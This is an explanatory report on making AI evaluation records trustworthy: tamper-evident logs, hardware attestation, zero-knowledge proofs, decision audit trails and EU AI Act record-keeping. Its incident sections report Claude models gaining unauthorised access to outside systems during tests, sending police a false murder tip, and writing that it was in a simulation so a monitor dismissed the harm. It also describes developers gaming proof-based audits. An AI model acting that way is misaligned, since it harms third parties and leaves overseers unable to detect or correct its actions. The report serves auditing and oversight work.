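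The check is impossible without the old root. If only the insurer has it, the insurer can replace it along with everything else. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) calculates a tiny probability that someone could alter a log undetected, but states that this assumes the roots have been preserved and exported outside the log. An auditor, a regulator or another company can act as a witness by storing each root and demanding a consistency proof before it accepts the next. Frequent roots are better, because if the insurer sends one only every Friday, someone can edit a record on Thursday without detection if it was added since the last root.

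A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, each consistent over time, and show one to the auditor and the other to customers. To expose this, witnesses have to compare their roots, a process called gossip. It helps if the operator signs every root together with the date and the number of records, because two different signed roots for the same number of records would prove that it kept two versions. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes its logging system for AI decisions as only "a local evidence mechanism" because it has no witnesses or gossip. The same is probably true of many company logs that people call tamper-evident.

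The best precedent is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. *Right to History* describes how Certificate Transparency records each certificate an issuer creates in public append-only logs built as Merkle trees. The system now covers billions of certificates, so the size of an evaluation log would not be an obstacle.

It is harder to reproduce the group of people who have a reason to check the log. A bank that finds a certificate it never requested for its own website knows at once that something is wrong. A developer could similarly spot a fake low score for its model in a public evaluation log. But if the developer submitted a fake high score itself, nobody else would be as well placed to recognise it.

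### Evidence that a run took place

A log protects a record once it has been entered, even if the record is false. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that when an outside party inspects a new model, the public can't confirm that the inspected model is the one they are using or that the transcript is complete.

The simplest remedy is a signed attestation, in which the tester lists the score and the hashes of the model, questions and settings, then signs the statement. It is only as reliable as the signer is honest. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, dismisses a provider's own receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". An independent tester's signature is better evidence, though the tester still has to know which model the provider supplied.

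Hugging Face's "verified" badge relies on the host of the test instead. A score file in Community Evals can include a verification token. According to Hugging Face, the badge appears if the token is valid, which means the evaluation ran with Inspect on HF Jobs, the company's service for running code on its own machines. The reader has to trust Hugging Face, but not whoever submitted the score. This badge is easy to confuse with the mark that the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* describes, which shows only who submitted a result.

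### Runs inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even the owner can't read or alter. It encrypts its memory and can sign an attestation listing the hashes of the software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses one to test a model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions. Both send their material encrypted. The environment decrypts it, runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. If the model later runs in such an environment, a user can get proof that a reply came from the model with that score.

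Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. They report an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure compares a CPU without the enclave to the GPU, and the enclave more than doubles the CPU's cost. The enclave handled 1.84 tokens a second and the GPU 202. Compression may have lowered the model's MMLU accuracy, which was 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

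Most of that overhead comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce it to about five times. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) later tested models of up to 30 billion parameters on one such GPU. It reports a clear delay for users and lower throughput, and advises operators to measure each model instead of assuming the same overhead for all. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected GPUs couldn't work in groups, which ruled out the largest models. Newer systems that encrypt the links between several GPUs, described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), are removing this limit.

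Trusted hardware can also be combined with a log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for a public agency that uses a model to assess funding applications. The agency would put each attestation in a log built on a Merkle tree. An outsider could then check five things:

- the signature comes from genuine hardware;
- the hardware loaded the approved model, prompt and marking rules;
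- the output matches its hash;
- the application matches the file the agency received;
- a trusted timestamp is earlier than any complaint.

Anyone relying on an attestation has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack trusted execution environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But each extra system is another place from which the weights or questions could leak. Song adds that GPU attestation doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

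### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For a language model, the developer first publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights. Each reply then comes with a proof that those weights produced it. The person checking the proof doesn't need the weights or a GPU, and doesn't have to trust the hardware's maker.

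These proofs used to be practical only for fairly small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so proving its inference takes much less computation than its size suggests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 in about nine seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, adds that only one other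 system had proved this model before, and it needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and explains what a FlashProve proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if someone cuts a reply short, the proof still works for the shorter version. Sable checks the entire reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped. However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable is meant for open models.

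Another way to reduce the work is to prove only part of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters into 163 chunks. The operator commits to the values that pass between chunks, then proves the first chunk, the last and three others chosen at random. If only one of the other 161 is false, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of checking it, and it would take 160 independent audits to raise that chance to 95%. The operator could also fake a chunk, see which ones are drawn and start again until the draw misses the fake chunk. Each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds on a small model. The random choice therefore has to come from a source outside the operator's control, after the operator has committed.

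| System | Model | Measured cost | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48 times the price of a GPU run | A whole benchmark run |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | One inference |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | One token per request, by default |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the time needed to run its own version of the model | Every token of a reply |
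| Seal, Then Sample | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,259 seconds | 5 of 163 chunks |

The multiples have different baselines, so they don't show which system is cheapest.

FlashProve's one-token limit matters less for a multiple-choice test that asks for a single letter. For 1,000 questions, each in a request of 1,024 tokens, one GPU would take about 2.6 hours to produce the proofs at 110 tokens a second. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes, and checking them at 17 seconds each would take another 4.7 hours. A company could do this for an important release. At the same speed, proving the billion tokens that UK AISI's Cybench run was allowed would take 105 days. An agent's transcript is also usually far longer than the 1,024 tokens FlashProve works with.

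Another limitation of FlashProve and Sable is that both prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers. They do this because the approximate decimal arithmetic that models normally use can give slightly different results on different machines. Solberg reports that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagrees with the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The effect on a test score may be small, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. But as Lim and Yong note, proving a whole-number rerun isn't evidence that the ordinary run took place.

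Song's *FlashProve-Next* tries to solve this by recording the ordinary calculation as it happens and proving random samples of it. Under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. The main test took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so this approach is still far from covering the models companies sell.

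The software may also contain errors. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct with the proof checker Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the code that people run all match.

### The four-case test

Suppose four things go wrong at the insurer. Someone edits a recorded score from 0.71 to 0.81. Someone deletes the record of a bad run. An engineer enters 0.81 for a run that scored 0.71, so the record is false from the start. A team correctly records a score of 0.81 from a badly designed test. The table shows which methods would detect each problem.

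| Method | Edited score | Deleted run | False entry | Bad test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage and a second approver | Yes, unless an administrator helps | Yes, unless an administrator helps | Only if the approver checks the harness log | Only if the approver studies the test |
| Signed record | Yes, unless the signer signs again | No | No | No |
| Merkle tree with outside witnesses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
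| Hugging Face's token | Only if the token covers the score | No | Same condition, and only if Hugging Face is honest | No |
| Trusted hardware | Yes | No | Yes, if the hardware is sound | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The witnessed tree catches a deletion because nobody can reproduce the old root without the missing record's hash. It proves that something is gone, but the score is lost unless someone kept a copy. (A run that never entered the repository leaves no hash to miss.)

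Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs don't help with a deleted run because people can throw the evidence away. The EvalEval Coalition notes that a model's owner on Hugging Face can hide a result, and a verification token doesn't bring it back. Attestable Audits sends its results to a public log, which would expose a later deletion. But whoever controls the computer could cut the connection before a bad score is sent, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that block communication from their analysis. If an outside witness logged the start of each run, a run whose result was blocked would at least leave an entry without a score.

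The log preserves the false score of 0.81 just as it would a true one. The attested methods catch the false entry because the engineer has no valid attestation for 0.81, but they work only if readers also compare the model's hash or commitment with the product's. The version of Llama 4 that voters saw on Chatbot Arena differed from the one Meta released, and publishing a commitment for each would have made the difference obvious.

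None of the cryptographic methods detects a badly designed test, and a developer can exploit this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy or fairness. It showed that a developer who knows the audit questions can design training data so that the model passes. One such model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. The proof was valid because the model did get the audit score. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable, although three of those six left out details needed for a firm verdict.

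Their remedy is for the developer to commit to the finished model before the auditor draws fresh questions, and for the auditor not to reuse questions the developer has seen. This prevents the developer from preparing for the test but doesn't correct a faulty answer key. Attestable Audits releases only one overall score, so an outsider couldn't use it to find 50 wrong answers in the key. The sealed environment could also release a hash of the item-level file. An inspector with permission to read the file could then look for bad questions and know that nobody had changed the answers since the run.

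## Tracing a decision back to its test results

A score can be genuine and unaltered and still have played no part in the decision it supposedly supports. The record of the evaluation run would not show whether a release committee lowered the pass mark after seeing the result, or read the result only after promising customers a launch date.

An audit trail needs to record the threshold and the date it was set, the reviewer's name, the committee's decision, any exceptions, and the tests the team repeated after a change. A single result may need links to several decisions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three kinds of decision that the company's safety tests inform: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards go with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on.

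### A release at the insurer

Suppose the insurer wants to offer its customers a claims assistant built on model B. Its audit trail has seven entries.

| Date | What happened | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The committee sets two pass marks: 80% on the 500-question claims test and 95% refusals on the 1,000-request privacy test | A memo giving the reasons for both figures |
| 30 October | The team runs both tests and gets 82.0% and 93.8% | Runs 412 and 413 |
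| 3 November | A reviewer from another team finds two wrong answers marked as right on the claims test, which lowers that score to 81.6% | The two answers and their original marks |
| 6 November | The committee allows a pilot with 2,000 customers despite the privacy score, if staff check every reply that contains personal details. The exception ends on 18 December. One member objects | Runs 412 and 413, and the objection |
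| 20 November | The supplier updates model B | The old and new version numbers |
| 24 November | The team repeats both tests and gets 80.8% and 95.7% | Runs 431 and 432 |
| 27 November | The committee ends the exception and approves the assistant for all customers | Runs 431 and 432 |

An auditor can see that the committee chose its pass marks 25 days before the first results, and that the reviewer didn't work for the team that ran the tests. The audit trail also shows who accepted the failed privacy test, on what condition and for how long.

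From 20 to 24 November, the pilot customers were using a version of the model that nobody at the insurer had tested. No entry records this, but the auditor can work it out from the dates. There is also no evidence that staff checked the replies during the pilot, so the auditor would ask for their records.

The final claims score of 404 right answers out of 500 has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the model's true accuracy could easily be below 80%. The committee would have needed about 415 right answers to be 95% confident that it was above 80%, and neither run produced that many. The committee should have decided in October whether the pass mark applied to the score itself or to the lower end of its margin of error, because by late November everyone knew which reading would allow the release.

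### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

Sometimes a company has to search its past runs for something nobody thought to look for at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each agency.

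The report followed several months of searching through stored transcripts. According to a letter from members of Congress, Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Fortune (2026) reports that the first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs. These were cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company relied on AI agents to search these runs. They found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

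The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August, while assembling records for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone undetected for about seven months. The members of Congress, relying on Anthropic's earlier account, had dated the first incident to April.

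Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic could not have done any of this if it had kept only scores. But even a complete index could have misled the search, because in all four incidents the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access when a configuration mistake had left the connection open. If each record had copied "no internet" from the test plan, a search for runs with internet access would have missed these runs. A repository should therefore record both the connections the sandbox was supposed to allow and the ones it actually made.

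A much less technical case attracted the most attention in October. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic told the police it had discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police first heard about it on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

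Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as it had finished its technical review. That accounts for roughly the last nine days, and the design of the earlier searches probably explains much of the other 72. The July search covered only cybersecurity tests, whereas this model was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages. The model was supposed to be online, so a scan for internet access would not have distinguished its run from others like it. Its instructions ruled out actions such as logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms, so a check for broken rules might also have missed it. Anthropic was looking for incidents as serious as the first four, and it considers the October cases much less severe, so it might have passed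 over the run even if it was among the 481 million.

A more useful index would list every action that changed something outside the sandbox, including each form a model submitted. Someone could then read the day's list the next morning. Anthropic has since moved towards catching problems during the run. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The company has also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

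Searches should not rely too heavily on what a model writes about its own actions. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitoring software on the transcripts of the main incidents, the software missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the harm as simulated.

### OpenAI's reviews before release

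OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, sets out a formal series of decisions on whether a model can move from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and then to public release. Each move requires a review. During research, models train in sandboxes without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Public release also requires protection against misuse by customers.

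The reviews are meant to draw on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. A document called a safety case is therefore not yet as strong evidence of safety in AI as it would be in aviation.

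A process like this needs more than a signed form at each stage:

- A model changes throughout training, so the safety case has to name the checkpoints that staff tested and state how much further training they can do before they must test again.
- The 35-second claim needs the times of the order and of the last output for every drill, including the failed ones.
- If reviewers allow staff to use a model on the condition that someone monitors it, the reviewers at the next stage need evidence that the monitoring took place.

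An audit trail needs separate entries for advice and decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If the trail recorded only the outcome, the committee couldn't tell from it when the leaders had overruled their advisers.

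The trail also has to include models that are never released. The risk assessment in OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, those it uses internally. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an internal research model, and a repository organised around product launches might have left out its runs.

### Tracing down, tracing up and sampling

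Auditors can start from a claim and look for the runs that support it. Accountants call this vouching, and use it to check that a company didn't invent the sales in its accounts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) suits this method because part of its argument consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that a model is very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment running through all its behaviour. Its four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and an assessment of their alignment.

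An auditor could take the alignment assessment, list its tests, find the runs and open their transcripts. This might reveal that a test used an older checkpoint or that a score was weaker than it appeared in the summary. For the claim about earlier models, the auditor would need records of models that Anthropic may since have retired. Claim 7, that the company has considered the right threats, is probably more a matter of judgement, so the auditor should look for a written argument and the name of someone who challenged it.

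Vouching can't reveal evidence that the company left out, so to find it, auditors have to start from the runs and check what happened to each one. Suppose the insurer's repository has 35 consecutively numbered runs of the claims assistant, from 398 to 432. The committee cited four. Another 24 are labelled exploratory, and five crashed. The remaining two are complete, decisive runs with poor scores. Every statement in the committee's papers may be true, but the auditor now has to ask the team why the committee never saw those two runs.

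Nobody can check every record in a large repository this way, so auditors take samples. If 2% of records are defective (for example, because the score doesn't match the log), each randomly chosen record has a 98% chance of being sound. The chance of finding at least one defect in 150 records is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.952, or about 95%

The size of the repository makes almost no difference once it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 150 is about as informative for a repository of a million records as for one of 10,000. However, finding no defects in the sample doesn't prove that the repository has none. If 1% of the records were defective, the auditor would find no defects in the sample 22% of the time.

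| Share of records that are defective | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every defect they see. If they miss one in five, a sample of 150 has only a 91% chance of exposing a 2% defect rate, and they need 186 records to restore the chance to 95%. As with transcripts, the auditors have to choose the sample themselves.

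A simple random sample can also miss the records that matter most. If 140 of the insurer's 10,000 records support a release decision, a sample of 150 will contain about two of them, so the auditor should check all 140 and sample the rest. Random sampling is nearly useless for finding very rare events. It took a targeted search to find the seven runs, among 481 million transcripts, that were involved in Anthropic's four incidents. A random sample of 150 transcripts would have had about a 1 in 460,000 chance of including one of those runs.

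Auditors can also repeat a few tests. Rerunning the insurer's claims test would cost around $2, at $3 per million tokens. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each, so repeating many of them would cost much more. If a supplier has withdrawn the model, auditors can still rescore the stored answers. This checks the scoring but not whether the model gave those answers.

Researchers can also use a stored transcript to restart the model from a point partway through. In one incident, Anthropic's research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, which looked reassuring. But when researchers restarted it from different points in the transcript, it carried on in most of the attempts, so although the original result was accurate, the model had probably stopped by luck.

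### Audit Cards and levels of assurance

The value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditors could see. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard way to report this and other context. A card covers six things: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, their methods, the resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the audit, and how others could review their findings. Most of the evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access to the model.

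A card for the insurer might state that the auditors chose 150 records themselves, read the transcripts for 40 and had no access to the supplier's bills. A reader would then know that the audit could have found false scores but probably not unlogged runs.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the depth of audits comparable. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. As the levels rise, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own claims. An evaluation repository might likewise give auditors more access at higher levels.

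| Level | Access an auditor would plausibly need |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The records behind the main claims, a selection of transcripts and a way to run some tests |
| AAL-2 | The whole index, decision records and interviews with staff, with the auditor choosing the samples |
| AAL-3 | Direct access to logs of computing use, so that the auditor can look for missing runs |
| AAL-4 | A continuous feed of runs and decisions, with evidence that the company can't alter or withhold |

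Recent arrangements at the largest developers don't fit neatly into one row. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of its model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing findings. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. This access is wide, but the initial agreement lasts only eight weeks, which is far from continuous verification.

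Both companies entered into these arrangements voluntarily. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. Transluce does this kind of work and has an interest in more of it, but his point holds regardless, because outsiders learned about the false tip when Anthropic chose to tell them. OpenAI now supports two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

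### Candid testing and legal exposure

Engineers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their notes will write less in them. A manager may even decide not to run a test, because a bad result on file looks worse than no result. These fears have some basis. ABC News reports that OpenAI's July incident led to a lawsuit. After Anthropic published its own incidents, members of Congress asked for a complete timeline, the results of its experiments and METR's full findings. A company with a detailed trail has more to hand over and less reason to refuse.

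However, poor records don't remove the exposure. The Philadelphia police had their own copy of the false tip, with the time it arrived. Without a transcript, Anthropic would have been just as responsible for the tip and much less able to explain it. The police also objected to the delay, which better searching could have shortened.

A company can reduce the chilling effect by requiring the trail to include runs, scores, thresholds and decisions, but not every speculative message between engineers. Early judgements should be dated and include a note of the evidence behind them. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the model. After more analysis, it found that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and it admitted that its first account had been too confident. A trail that shows what people knew at each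 point makes it harder to present an honest revision as a cover-up.

Staff also need protection when they report bad results. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A company could similarly promise not to punish anyone for recording a failed test, while still punishing people who hide one.

These measures help companies that make honest mistakes. A company that knowingly released a dangerous system after a failed test would still be worse off in court with a good audit trail than without one. This gives regulators and customers a reason to require the trail instead of leaving the choice to the company.

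## Using evaluation records as regulatory evidence

The EU AI Act already requires companies to keep some of these records. It has one set of rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Both sets require evidence of testing, but neither requires a company to keep that evidence in one repository.

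The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the main documentation duties survived. However, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

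### The file for a high-risk system

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses. The insurer's claims assistant probably isn't on the list, but a tool that prices health insurance for individuals is. If the insurer builds such a tool and uses it under its own name, the Act treats the insurer as the provider, and providers have most of the duties.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. The section on testing must include the procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, along with "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Other parts of the annex require the system's accuracy for the groups of people it is meant for, and an explanation of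 why the metrics suit the system.

The word "all" means that a file can't include only the flattering reports. But the Act doesn't define a test report, so a team could avoid this requirement by not writing a report on a bad run. The harness log of that run would still seem to be a "test log". A cautious insurer should assume that both "test log" and "test report" cover its failed runs.

The annex is less specific about test conditions. It lists the software versions, the hardware the system is meant to run on and the computing resources used in testing, but not prompts, temperature or reply length. An authority could argue that "testing procedures" includes these settings. Without a record of them, the insurer couldn't explain a drop like the one on its claims test, where a shorter reply limit alone lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.71.

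Article 17 also requires the provider to have written procedures for tests before, during and after development, and to state how often it will run them. An authority could compare that schedule with the dates in the repository. If the insurer promised quarterly tests but has records for only two quarters of 2028, the authority could see the gap without reading any scores.

Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design. They don't escape the duty to document.

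For most uses in Annex III, including insurance pricing, the provider checks its own documentation and declares that the system complies, and no outsider reads the documentation before launch. Some other systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products. A notified body can ask for more evidence or tests, and it has to run tests itself if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It gets access to the trained model only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

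### Ten years for documents and six months for logs

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If the insurer starts using its pricing tool in March 2028, it has to keep the file until March 2038. On a plain reading, the insurer could then delete the launch test records even if it were still using the tool in 2039, although it would still have to keep current documentation. The insurer would be wise to keep the whole file until ten years after it last uses the tool.

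The Act has separate rules on operational logs. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Companies that use somebody else's system have the same duty under Article 26.

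The minimum retention period for documents is 20 times that for logs, so an investigator could have the documents but not the logs. Suppose an insurer's pricing tool quotes a customer too high a premium in June 2028, and the customer complains in 2030. The insurer still has its signed test report from 2027, but if it kept logs for only six months, nobody can see what the tool did with that customer's application. Data protection law may prevent the insurer from keeping everything. It could instead have staff check the tool's answers on a random sample of applications every quarter and store the score as an evaluation record, which it could keep after deleting the personal data.

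An authority can request the documentation and logs if it gives its reasons. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents through that authority and can ask it to organise tests if the documents are insufficient. The public sees much less. The EU's database of high-risk systems includes the instructions for use for most systems. These must state the accuracy the provider measured, but the database doesn't include the test reports behind that figure.

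Authorities also cannot be relied on to preserve evaluation records, because Article 78 requires them to request only data that is strictly necessary and to delete it once they no longer need it. If the provider loses its file after an inspection, the inspectors may not have a copy. Each member state has its own rules for keeping the documents available if the provider goes bankrupt.

### What general-purpose models need

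Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document their testing process and evaluation results. Annex XI requires more detail for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could cause harm on a very large scale. Their providers must describe their evaluation strategies, including the results, criteria, metrics and method for finding the model's limitations. They must also describe any adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

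Annex XI accepts results from public test protocols or from "other evaluation methodologies", so a provider can rely on private tests that nobody outside the company can repeat. It also doesn't set a format, so a provider could satisfy it with a long PDF. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would find it hard to compare such PDFs.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's powers. The Commission can request documents under Article 91, and evaluate a model or demand access to it under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

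The Commission can also impose these fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. A provider with safe models but disorganised records therefore still risks a fine, because it might omit a result it doesn't know exists.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal exchanges with providers, as the Commission's first choice. The Commission can use its formal powers when these dialogues aren't enough.

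The first formal requests for information went out within a month, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions sent to more than 30 companies have little to do with test records.

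The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the incidents in which their models left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office sent the requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission further asked how many incidents took place, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

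A company needs good transcripts to answer the first of those questions. Anthropic's initial search missed one of its four incidents, so even an honest reply based on that search would have been wrong.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests, and the requests had not led to any fine or recall. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, but this doesn't show that the Commission had forced either company to provide access. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission's powers took effect.

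It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. But the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Good records can establish the facts this question depends on, though not how the law should be interpreted. For each run, the companies would need the date, the exact model version, the date that version went on the market (if it did) and the outside connections the sandbox actually made.

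The AI Office may struggle to review the records it receives. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only 40 of the Office's employees worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

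### The Model Report

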